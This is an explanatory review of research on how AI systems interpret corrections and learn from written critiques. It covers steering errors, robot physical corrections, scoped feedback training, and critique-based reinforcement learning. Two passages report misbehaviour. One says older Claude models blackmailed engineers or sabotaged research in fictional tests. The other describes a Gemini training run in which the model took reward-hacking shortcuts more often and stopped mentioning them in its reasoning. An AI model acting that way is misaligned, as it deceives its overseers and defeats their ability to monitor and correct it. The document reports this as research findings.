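Llama 3.3 70B was less accurate when asked to move two attributes in opposite directions if they usually rise together. Difficult texts are usually formal, and when Chang and colleagues asked the model only to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Its median steering error was 0.40 when they asked for both attributes to move in the same direction and 0.54 when they asked for opposite changes, such as harder to read but less formal.

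Better prompts did little to reduce side effects. The standard prompt already told the models not to change anything else. Replacing that sentence with specific editing suggestions lowered Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44, but orthogonality, the measure of side effects, stayed high. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median steering error than any other model with one. Each further doubling of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.03. Whoever chooses the best attempt also has to know the exact target.

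### What reinforcement learning repaired

Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. They simplified the task to reading difficulty and formality, with a request to change only one of them, and gave a higher reward for a smaller steering error. The average scores on 64 new texts were:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
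|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Before training, the model returned 13 percent of the texts unchanged, and its miscalibration was about what it would have scored by returning all of them unchanged. Training stopped the copying and removed most of the error in distance. It didn't reduce side effects, although the copied texts, which have none, made orthogonality before training a little lower. Rewarding the model only for avoiding side effects nearly eliminated them, but miscalibration rose to 1.46, which is worse than returning every text unchanged.

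The trained model also handled requests to change both attributes, which it hadn't practised. Before training, orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.11 higher when the two changes went in opposite directions than when they went in the same direction. Training almost eliminated this gap, which Chang and colleagues take as evidence that the model had learned to control the attributes independently. However, the gap closed mostly because the easier, same-direction requests got worse, from 0.22 to 0.32, while the opposite-direction requests improved only from 0.33 to 0.32.

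In one example, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal. It changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added filler words throughout. The formality score fell by 17 points on its original scale, as requested, but the filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33. The longer sentences had the side effect of raising the reading level from about tenth grade to between twelfth and thirteenth. A human reader might not find the new version harder, so some of the measured side effects may come from the scoring formulas.

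### The missing measurements of people

None of these three studies asked people how big a change they mean by the words. Loyola and colleagues chose the cut-offs at 9 and 18 units, Chang and colleagues chose 0.2 and 0.5, and Tabach chose the order of the ten words with help from a grammar book's classification. The closest human evidence Tabach cites is a 1959 study by the psychologist Norman Cliff, which found that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" multiply an adjective's strength by a fairly stable amount. That suggests people use the words consistently, but it doesn't show how many units of redness or what percentage of working time each word stands for. Tabach plans to give the same ten words to human participants.

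Without such measurements, it's hard to say that a model's "much" is too big. Qwen's 76-unit step is wrong for an overseer who says "much more red" when 24 units are missing, but could be right for someone who uses the phrase only for changes as large as grey to scarlet. A speaker's meaning also depends on which other words she could have used. Three findings don't depend on a human standard: a model gives several words the same meaning, its steps have large gaps between them, and it changes things nobody mentioned.

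A designer's software could, for example, measure how far its model moves for each word, as Loyola and colleagues did, and then rescale the steps to match what designers mean. The designer wouldn't have to learn how the model interprets each word, but the software would need data on how large a change designers intend by it.

### Does exact feedback solve the problem?

An instruction to delete 12 words means the same to everyone, so exact feedback removes the guesswork about how much to change. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program checked each draft and reported everything still wrong with it, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix it. In one task, the draft had to have an exact number of words and include a few required ones. The program reported the current count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any required words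 that were missing. The other tasks involved placing particular words, avoiding forbidden ones, or keeping to a set number of sentences. Each of three groups of tasks had 480 cases.

Average success across the three groups ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 99.0 percent. Even the strongest models needed several rounds to get the length right:

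| Percentage of drafts meeting the length task | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 3.1 | 16.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

As long as the overseer can keep giving exact feedback, it almost solves the problem for the best models in 2026, but not for many smaller ones. Models differ in how well they revise as well as in the quality of their first drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised the same drafts, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others.

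Jiang and colleagues measured the steps directly by giving ten small and mid-sized models the same texts and asking them to add or delete between 1 and 50 words. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90 percent of the time, but 21 percent of its edits increased the error. Only about 4 percent went the wrong way, so about 17 percent must have gone the right way but more than twice as far as requested. These were probably mostly requests for one or two words, where overshooting by a few words is enough. Qwen3 8B left the word count unchanged half the time. Qwen3 32B tended to delete too much and add too little. Another Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, typically left the length unchanged for any request between deleting 10 words and adding 20.

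Making single edits of the right size wasn't enough for success either. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits were close to the requested size, but it finished fewer than a third of the length tasks. Many models got stuck. In 85 percent of failures on the length task, the model produced a draft identical to one it had already tried, and models that did this early were much less likely to recover.

Two small models repeated themselves less when the earlier conversation was removed and they saw only their current draft and the latest report. Llama 3.1 8B was 42 percentage points more likely to write something new, and GLM-4 9B was 49 points more likely. But final success rose only from 11 to 22 percent for Llama and from 3 to 8 percent for GLM. On other tasks and models, removing the conversation sometimes made repetition more common. When the researchers extended the limit to 32 revisions, only 12 of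 144 failures succeeded.

### Repeated vague and targeted requests

At the other extreme, a user can keep typing "improve it". In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B over 12 turns of requests, on 50 problems each in scientific ideas, programming and mathematics. Some requests were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it"), and others gave a direction, such as "more novel and surprising" or a rewrite for maximum speed.

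The directions mostly worked, but had harmful side effects. Requests for novelty made ideas more original in the early turns and less feasible later on. Requests for practicality raised Claude's feasibility and clarity scores to near perfect by the eighth turn. When the researchers asked for faster code, Claude's score for keeping the solution in proportion to the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4 out of 10. Its code passed the tests 90 percent of the time on the first turn and almost never by the fourth. In response to the vague requests, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length.

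Mathematics was the exception. Asking the models to elaborate on each step led to correct final answers 74 to 82 percent of the time for Claude, Llama and GPT-OSS, and most new solutions came after the seventh turn. Asking for an alternative method, also a targeted request, was much less useful. Elaboration may work because it prompts the model to recheck each step without telling it to change anything.

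A Gemini model scored the ideas, the code quality and the mathematics, and the study did not include a comparison with people revising their own work after the same requests. The set-up was also unusually harsh because, from the second turn on, the model being tested saw only its last answer and the new request, not the original problem. It could easily lose track of what its code was for.

The requests were also the same every turn, whatever the model had written. A message that the overseer would send regardless of the draft carries no information about the draft, so the twelfth "make it faster" was no evidence that the code was still too slow. A real user would presumably have stopped asking once the program was fast enough or had stopped working.

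## Working out what a correction applies to

A correction is usually about one case, and the learner has to decide which other cases it covers. Suppose the hospital's assistant also schedules staff. It predicts that the surgical ward will be half empty on Tuesday night, so it transfers two surgical nurses to the short-staffed medical ward. The ward manager says "don't do that". The assistant can easily cancel the transfer, but how it should handle the next one depends on what was wrong with this one.

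### Wrong facts, wrong goals and bad execution

The assistant could have a fact wrong, have the goal wrong, or have carried out a good plan badly.

| What was wrong | Why the manager objected | What the assistant should change | What it should do next time surgery is quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Surgeons have added operations, so the surgical ward will be full on Tuesday | Its figure for that ward, and anything based on the figure, such as the meal order | Transfer nurses |
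| The goal | She wants patients to keep the same nurses, even if another ward is short-staffed | The weight it puts on continuity, for every ward and every night | Leave the nurses where they are |
| The execution | The assistant entered the day shift instead of the night shift | How it enters shifts | Transfer nurses, on the right shift |

If the problem was the shift, the assistant should even make Tuesday's transfer after all, once it has fixed the entry.

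The manager may also be acting on information that, unlike the surgical schedule, will never appear in the assistant's data. Perhaps one of the nurses has confided that her ex-husband is a patient on the medical ward. In that case, the assistant should cancel the transfer and change almost nothing else.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it had a fact wrong, a 20 percent chance that it had the goal wrong, a 10 percent chance that it made an execution error and a 30 percent chance that the manager has a private reason. The following week, surgery really is quiet. If the assistant had the goal wrong because the manager cares about continuity, she has a 90 percent chance of objecting to another transfer. Otherwise, the chance is 10 percent. The overall chance that she objects is 26 percent, so an assistant that gave up transfers after one "don't do that" would probably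 be wrong.

Proposing the transfer would also help the assistant find out what she meant. The probability that the goal was wrong rises from 20 to 69 percent if she objects again, and falls to about 3 percent if she accepts. Asking her whether she meant this transfer or all of them could resolve the uncertainty even faster.

Private reasons are harder, because more data won't help the assistant predict them. If the manager has a private reason to reject one transfer in ten, the best the assistant can do is learn that rate and give her time to object before it tells the nurses. But it may find a false pattern in her objections. Suppose it records ten yes-or-no details about each transfer, such as whether the nurse is senior, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. If she rejects three transfers for unrelated reasons, there is a 94 percent chance that all three have the same answer for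 at least one detail, so the assistant will nearly always have a rule like "never move senior nurses" that explains them. The transfers she accepted would disprove most of these rules, so the assistant should learn from those too.

### Updating one goal at a time

Robotics researchers ran into a version of this problem in the late 2010s. When a person pushed Bajcsy and colleagues' robot, it changed the weight on every feature the push affected, as if the person had intended all of the effects. But it's hard to push a robot arm with seven joints so that it lowers a cup without also tilting it. The robot then learns to tilt the cup, and the person has to push again to correct it. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) call this unintended learning in *Physical Interaction as Communication*.

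Their remedy, first published in 2018, assumes that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot puts all features on a common scale, finds the one that changed most and updates only that feature's weight. If a push changes the cup's height by 0.3 and its angle by 0.1, the robot updates only the weight for height. The rule can pick the wrong feature. If the push changes the height by 0.1 and the angle by 0.15, the robot learns only about the angle, even if the person cared only about height.

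In a simulation, an artificial overseer tried to lower the cup but also tended to pull it towards itself. The overseer had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time. The two methods did equally well when the overseer was perfectly accurate.

Twelve people then tried both methods on a real arm. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, updating one weight at a time brought the learned weights closer to the right ones. When only the height needed correcting, updating one weight at a time was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height. The worse result for height is surprising, since a task with one thing wrong seems to fit the method's assumption best. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot learned nothing about height from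 them. Participants felt that they had less to undo with the one-at-a-time method, but it didn't significantly reduce the time or force they used for corrections.

A person pushes a robot's arm at only one point on its path, so the robot also has to decide how much of the path the push applies to. The narrowest interpretation changes only that point, which leaves a kink in the path. Zhang and Dragan (2019), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, compared ways of extending the change to the rest of the path. Their simulations and user study suggest that less literal measures of the distance between paths, which can link each point to its neighbours, capture people's intentions better, particularly in uncluttered spaces.

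A push applies much more widely if the robot responds by changing a weight than if it only bends its path. Losey and colleagues point out that a robot that learns to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next. That is useful if the person cares about tables in general, but not if they only wanted the cup to pass under a lamp.

Several pushes may also be related, so *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot interpret them as a sequence. In principle, the robot can then recognise when a second push only repairs a side effect of the first.

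### Corrections that no known goal explains

Updating one weight at a time still assumes that the person's concern is on the robot's list of features. If someone wants the cup kept away from their body and the robot has no feature for that, it will attribute the push to whichever known feature changed most. Xie and colleagues' robot could detect a missing feature after many failed corrections. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tried to detect one from a single push.

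Their robot estimates β, the person's reliability, instead of assuming a fixed value. It compares the push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

estimated β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ is how much they dislike effort. Suppose the robot has only one feature, the cup's height, and someone pushes with a force of 3 units down and 4 sideways. The squared force is 25, but a push straight down would have needed only 9, so 16 of the 25 look wasted. If the sideways part had been 1 unit, the waste would have been 1 and β sixteen times higher. A wasteful push suggests the person was trying to do something the robot has no feature for.

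The robot then converts β into a probability that the push concerns a known feature. To set up this conversion, Bobu and colleagues told people what to correct, recorded their pushes, and measured which values of β were typical when the robot had the relevant feature and when it didn't. The higher the probability, the closer the robot's update is to its usual one. If the probability is zero, the robot doesn't change its weights.

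Twelve people each made single corrections to the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. Bobu and colleagues analysed the recordings with different features removed from the robot's list, and found that β was significantly higher for pushes about features still on the list. Pushes about removed features also noticeably changed the listed ones, so a robot that assumed every push was about a listed feature would have learned something false from them.

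The method can fail when a known feature changes along with the missing one. In a related test, 12 people guided the arm through a whole task while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a feature that wasn't on the robot's list. Some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, which was on the list. From one of these paths, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people's paths didn't avoid the laptop, and when the robot considered all 12 together, its confidence was low again. Similarly, if the nurse with the private reason happens to be senior, a rule about senior nurses will fit until the manager approves a transfer that breaks it.

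Both methods also assume that every push corrects the robot's goals. Suppose the robot's camera places the laptop 10 cm from its true position, and the owner pushes the cup clear of the laptop. The push is efficient and affects a known feature, so the robot will trust it and start keeping the cup farther from every laptop, even though the camera caused the error.

### C3PO and feedback that spreads too far

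A language model has no short list of features to choose from, and one sentence of feedback could affect its answer to any prompt. Besides causing side effects within a single rewrite, feedback can change answers to unrelated questions. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call this overgeneralization. Their method, C3PO, turns a sentence of feedback into training data that includes examples of where it doesn't apply. Take the feedback that answers to specific Python coding questions should contain only code:

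1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts to which the feedback might apply, such as data structures in various languages.
2. For each category, it writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a basic queue class in Python. It also writes near-scope prompts, which look related but shouldn't be affected, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
3. The researchers add out-of-scope prompts from a public dataset, such as when the Haitian revolution began.
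4. The model that is to learn from the feedback answers all the prompts. It then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
5. Training makes the revised in-scope answers more likely than the originals, while penalising the model if its original answers to the other prompts become less likely.

The quantity that training minimises is

total loss = preference loss (in-scope) + λ₁ × imitation loss (out-of-scope) + λ₂ × imitation loss (near-scope)

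The preference loss falls as the model favours the revised answer over the original. The imitation loss is low when the model still gives its original answer a high probability, and the two λs set how strongly to discourage changes outside the scope. Each piece of feedback came with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts. When Stephan and colleagues replaced the imitation loss with a stricter one, which made the model match all of its original word probabilities, the model followed the feedback much less well on prompts where the feedback applied.

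The researchers tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 pieces of feedback, half written by them and half by GPT-4. The in-scope score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how much better the new answers follow the feedback than the old ones. The other score measures how much the answers to near-scope and out-of-scope prompts changed, in either direction, and its ideal value is 0.

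| Method | In-scope improvement | Change outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training to imitate revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference loss only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Compared with putting the feedback in the prompt, C3PO produced about a sixth less improvement where the feedback applied and 70 percent less change elsewhere. The prompt had told the model to apply the feedback only where it was relevant, but that instruction wasn't enough for this model. Newer models may be much better at judging relevance, which would make the simple prompt more competitive.

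In a smaller test, the researchers trained the model separately on two pieces of feedback and added the resulting weight changes together. Across ten such pairs, the combined model followed both pieces about as well as models trained on one, with no extra change outside the scope. A user's corrections could perhaps accumulate without retraining the model from scratch each time, but the test combined only two pieces of feedback, and a regular user might give hundreds.

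The results are better evidence of whether a model keeps to a given scope than of whether that scope is right. GPT-4 chose where each piece of feedback applied and also did most of the grading, so a model could score well by following GPT-4's interpretation even if the person had meant something else. All the feedback was written to apply only in some contexts, and the scope is explicit in the Python example. If the manager said only "don't do that", GPT-4 would have to guess which transfers the manager meant, and C3PO would then train that guess into the model.

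### Training on cases and training on reasons

Companies that develop language models face the same problem when they try to correct bad behaviour. An example of what to do in one situation fits both a narrow rule about similar situations and a broad principle. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Older Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional tests that gave them a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.

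The obvious correction was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, with the assistant behaving well. This reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the researchers used responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. However, this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a broader range of situations.

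A different dataset did better. In it, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, so it never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier dilemmas, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have), the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

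Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. This is plausible, but the larger set of dilemmas also contained ethical reasoning, and the model trained on it still did worse in the audits than the one trained on advice, so the reasons can't be the whole explanation. The advice also covered different situations and was written through a different process, either of which could have helped the training carry over. The cleanest comparison, 15 percent against 3, shows that reasons help on cases similar to the training data, but not that they widen the range of cases the training affects.

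A correction can also affect the wrong part of the model's output. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalized the model when it took shortcuts, meaning it earned the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could reduce it either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them.

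Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though not necessarily the increase in shortcuts. This was one small run, so the size of the effect could easily differ in others.

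Anyone judging the correction by the model's reasoning would have thought it was working. The hospital equivalent would be an assistant that responds to "don't do that" by leaving transfers out of its daily summary.

### What a reason adds to a correction

The manager could give her reason, such as "don't do that, surgery will be full". This rules out most explanations but not the private one, since she might use a full ward as an excuse. Suppose she would give this reason 70 percent of the time if it were true, and 10 percent of the time if she were really protecting the nurse's privacy. The probability that the assistant had a fact wrong then rises from 40 to 90 percent. The assistant can also check her reason against the surgical schedule, which it couldn't do with a bare "don't do that".

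But the assistant can't tell from the reason exactly where the correction stops applying. Surgery may be full this Tuesday or every Tuesday, and a ward at 85 percent capacity may or may not count as full. Reasons about goals are even less specific. The assistant can infer from "Patients like to keep the same nurses" that it should put more weight on continuity, but not how short-staffed the medical ward would have to be to justify a transfer. If the assistant's data doesn't record which nurses know which patients, it may not be able to apply the reason at all.

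A model that understands the scope may also fail to keep to it, as Mistral-7B's response to feedback in its prompt shows. A reason seems worth adding whenever it takes little effort, but an example of something the overseer would accept may be more useful for setting limits. If the manager says "don't do that, but Thursday's transfer is fine", the assistant learns that she doesn't object to transfers in general. C3PO's near-scope prompts serve the same purpose, except that GPT-4 has to guess what the person would accept.

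## Training language models on written critiques

If the ward manager tells the assistant "you left out the weekend's flu patients", it can fix Tuesday's forecast. But reading a critique doesn't change a language model's weights, so the assistant may make the same mistake in next week's conversation. For the correction to last, someone has to use the critique to train the model.

The usual approach turns feedback into a score. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for reasoning tasks, the model answers the same question several times, and training weights each answer by its score minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get a weight of 0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though questions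 like this are where it most needs to improve.

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much they compress the feedback, from those that keep the full critique to those that reduce a judgment to one number. Four methods use the critique itself:

| Method | What the model learns to do | What it keeps of the critique | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on revisions | Write the revised answer at the first attempt | Whatever the critique changed in the answer | The wording, and critiques that led to failed revisions |
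| Condition on feedback | Write answers that would get a given comment | The whole comment, as a description of the answer | The link between the mistake and its remedy |
| Match itself with the critique | Choose each word as if it had read the critique | Everything the model can already apply | Whatever it doesn't understand |
| Combine critiques with reward | Favour first answers and revisions that score above average | The revisions that the critique made possible | The wording |

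### Training on revisions

The most direct method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The overseer writes a critique.
3. The model revises its answer with the critique in the prompt.
4. Training makes the revision more likely as an answer to the original question, without the critique.

In the simplest version, which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues used in 2023, training maximises

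average of R × log P(revision | question)

where R is 1 if the revision is good and 0 if it isn't. The model learns nothing from a failed revision. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, fix this by subtracting the average score of the first answers from R. If the model gets a question right 20 percent of the time at the first attempt, a correct revision has a weight of 0.8 and a wrong one −0.2. If it already gets the question right 90 percent of the time, a correct revision has a weight of only 0.1.

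Subtracting the average score of the revisions, as GRPO would, works badly when the critiques are good. If each of eight revisions has a 95 percent chance of being right, all eight will be right 66 percent of the time. When that happens, every weight is zero, even if the first answers were all wrong.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on critiques from a Qwen3 model about 30 times its size. On Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who always tells the truth and who always lies, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 6 to 80 percent, while GRPO reached 37 percent. When the model could read critiques and revise during GRPO training, but didn't train on the revisions as first answers, it reached only 35 percent, because practice at using critiques didn't help when there were none to use. The gains were much smaller in competition mathematics, where accuracy on one benchmark was 55 percent,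 compared with 53 percent for GRPO.

### Asking for a good review

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, skip the revision. They put the overseer's comment in front of the question and train the model to write its original answer, good or bad. The objective is to maximise

average of log P(answer | question, comment)

The model learns which kinds of answers get which kinds of comments. To get a good answer from it later, the user puts a comment such as "correct and clear" in front of a new question. Luo and colleagues call the result a feedback-conditional policy. With perfect training, it follows Bayes' rule:

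P(answer | question, comment) ∝ P(answer | question) × P(comment | question, answer)

The prior is the distribution of answers the model would give without being asked for a particular comment. Suppose it answers a question correctly 20 percent of the time, and the overseer calls 90 percent of correct answers and 5 percent of wrong ones "correct and clear". Asking the model for an answer that would get that comment then raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82 percent.

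In a second stage, the model answers a prompt that includes a good review, and the overseer comments on the answer. The model then trains on the answer paired with the overseer's comment. If the prompt included "correct and clear" but the overseer wrote "the second step is wrong", the model learns to associate its answer with the overseer's comment.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5-nano as the overseer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0 to 28.8 percent after the first stage, less than the 30.4 percent from training on the model's correct answers. After the second stage it was 38.7 percent, compared with 38.4 for GRPO. On three general reasoning benchmarks it was 47.8 percent, compared with 47.5 for the best reward-based run. The last two comparisons are effectively ties, which shows that comments can do about as well as scores. The method still used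 some scores. The researchers picked one correct and one wrong answer to each question for the first stage, and used numerical scores to decide which comments counted as good reviews.

The model learned what the comments meant. On one mathematics benchmark, it was right 68.5 percent of the time when asked for an answer that would earn a glowing review and 17.1 percent when asked for one that would earn a terrible review.

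When some of the positive reviews praised conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues suspect a loop in which short answers are praised as concise, and training on that praise makes the next answers even shorter. Removing the comments about length solved the problem. "Concise" indicates a direction but not how far to go, so a model that receives it in every round can end up writing answers that are much too short, even if each comment is accurate.

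### Matching the model that has read the critique

A third method takes advantage of the fact that a model often understands a critique when it sees one. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduce SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation). After the model has answered and received feedback, it rereads its own answer with the feedback in the prompt. At each position, it calculates how likely it would now be to write each possible next token. Training then moves the model without the feedback towards these probabilities by minimising

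sum over positions of KL(P(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ P(next token | question, feedback, answer so far))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match.

For example, the researchers asked a model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote one using range(1, n + 1). The feedback was "Don't include n." When the model reread its answer with this feedback, it gave a lower probability to the part of the code that made the range include n, and the probabilities of most other tokens changed little. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on rereading, SDPO gives it a weight of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. GRPO would give every token the same weight. The feedback didn't specify where to change the code or by how much, so the model had to infer both.

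"All numbers from 1 to n" normally includes n, so the user in this example probably wanted something unusual. Training on the correction could make the model leave out n for everyone, unless a method like C3PO limits where the correction applies.

SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on 131 competitive programming problems from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO and 42.7 percent for training on successful revisions. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus a correct solution if the model had found one in another attempt at the same problem. In a slightly shorter comparison, the model scored 39.9 percent with only the messages and test results, 42.6 percent with only the solutions, and 48.3 percent with both. Much of the benefit therefore depended on combining correct solutions with information about errors.

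How well SDPO works depends on how well the learner can interpret its feedback. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. The target also has to stay fairly stable. When the copy of the model given the feedback changed as fast as the learner, training eventually broke down and accuracy never got above 36.1 percent. Accuracy reached 48.8 percent with a frozen copy and 50.6 percent with a copy that could move only slightly from its starting point.

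*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that a small training step towards a copy that earns more reward doesn't always increase the learner's reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 25 percent of the time, solves it by method B 25 percent of the time, and is wrong 50 percent of the time. A copy that has read a critique uses A 55 percent of the time, almost never uses B, and is wrong 45 percent of the time. The copy is better, but the KL objective penalises the learner most for using B, so the first training step mainly moves probability away from B. Much of that probability goes to wrong answers, so the learner gets worse before it gets better. The paper's alternative, DistIL, avoids the problem in this example by averaging the mismatch over the choices the copy would make instead of those the learner would make.

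*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) addresses the case where the copy uses the critique poorly. Its method alternates between training the copy to turn critiques into better answers and training the learner to match the copy.

### Critique-GRPO

The fourth method keeps GRPO and uses critiques to find good answers that the model wouldn't have found by itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, call their version Critique-GRPO:

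1. The model answers a question several times. Each answer gets a critique and a score of 1 or 0.
2. If none of the answers is correct, the model revises them all using the critiques. The method keeps a few revisions, choosing correct ones first.
3. The model trains on the first answers and the revisions together. As in GRPO, the weight of each is its score minus the average score of the whole group.

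The objective is the sum of two GRPO objectives:

J = J(first answers) + J(revisions)

Training on the revisions also puts more weight on tokens the model would rarely have chosen. Without this, the model would learn little from the most unfamiliar parts of a good revision.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000 mathematics questions and tested on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

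| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Correct revisions only | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| Best reward-only method | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" only | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO, "incorrect" plus the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, Critique-GRPO beat the best reward-only method by 4.4 points. The model achieved about 2 of those points even when it was told only that its answer was incorrect, with no explanation of the mistake. When the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, critiques with a randomly chosen revision contributed 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and putting extra weight on unfamiliar tokens added 3.1. This suggests that how strongly the model learns from a good revision matters at least as much as having one. The critiques still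 mattered, because the extra weight applies only to the revisions they produced.

Song and colleagues found another way to combine the two signals. As well as earning rewards, their model learns to predict the overseer's critique of its answer. The objective is to maximise

expected reward − λ × (average of −log P(critique | question, answer))

where λ sets the importance of predicting the critique. This trains on the wording that Critique-GRPO discards, and it gives the model something to learn from every failed answer. Accuracy on Knights and Knaves reached 88 percent, compared with 80 for the version that trained on revisions. After this training, the model could also critique and revise its own answers without an overseer.

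All of these tasks have answers that a program can check. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) used a similar mix of critiques and rewards to train a model to imitate people, for example in social conversations and as users of a chatbot. The model averaged 0.726 on ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO, but did worse than GRPO on two of them, playing characters from novels and imitating pupils' mistakes in mathematics. Critiques seem to help with subjective tasks too, though less reliably.

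### What a critique needs to contain

Nie and colleagues ran an early test of whether it matters that feedback gives a direction. They distinguish directional feedback, such as "this coffee is too hot for me", from feedback such as "the temperature is not quite right", which names the attribute to change but not the direction. A score gives neither the attribute nor the direction.

In their main test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to find the lowest point of four mathematical functions by choosing two numbers. The researchers ran ten trials of ten steps in each condition. The directional feedback was the function's slope at the current point, and the non-directional feedback indicated which of the two numbers to change. Both models searched more efficiently with feedback than with scores alone, and their final answers were about as good as those of gradient descent, a standard optimisation algorithm.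 GPT-4 could also make good use of the non-directional feedback. Surprisingly, its final answers were further from the lowest point than GPT-3.5's. Nie and colleagues suggest that this was because the models chose their own step sizes and had only ten steps.

The models could partly make up for missing directions by looking at their past attempts and writing their own advice on what to change. They did better this way than without feedback, but worse than with the real slope.

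The second test was to write poems with 7, 8, 9 or 10 syllables per line. The feedback gave the number of syllables in each line and whether to add or remove syllables. The system revised the poem-writing model's instructions and kept a revision only if the poems improved. This worked reliably, but the main comparison was with another optimiser, not with other kinds of feedback. The evidence that direction matters therefore comes mostly from the functions, where the feedback included steepness as well as direction.

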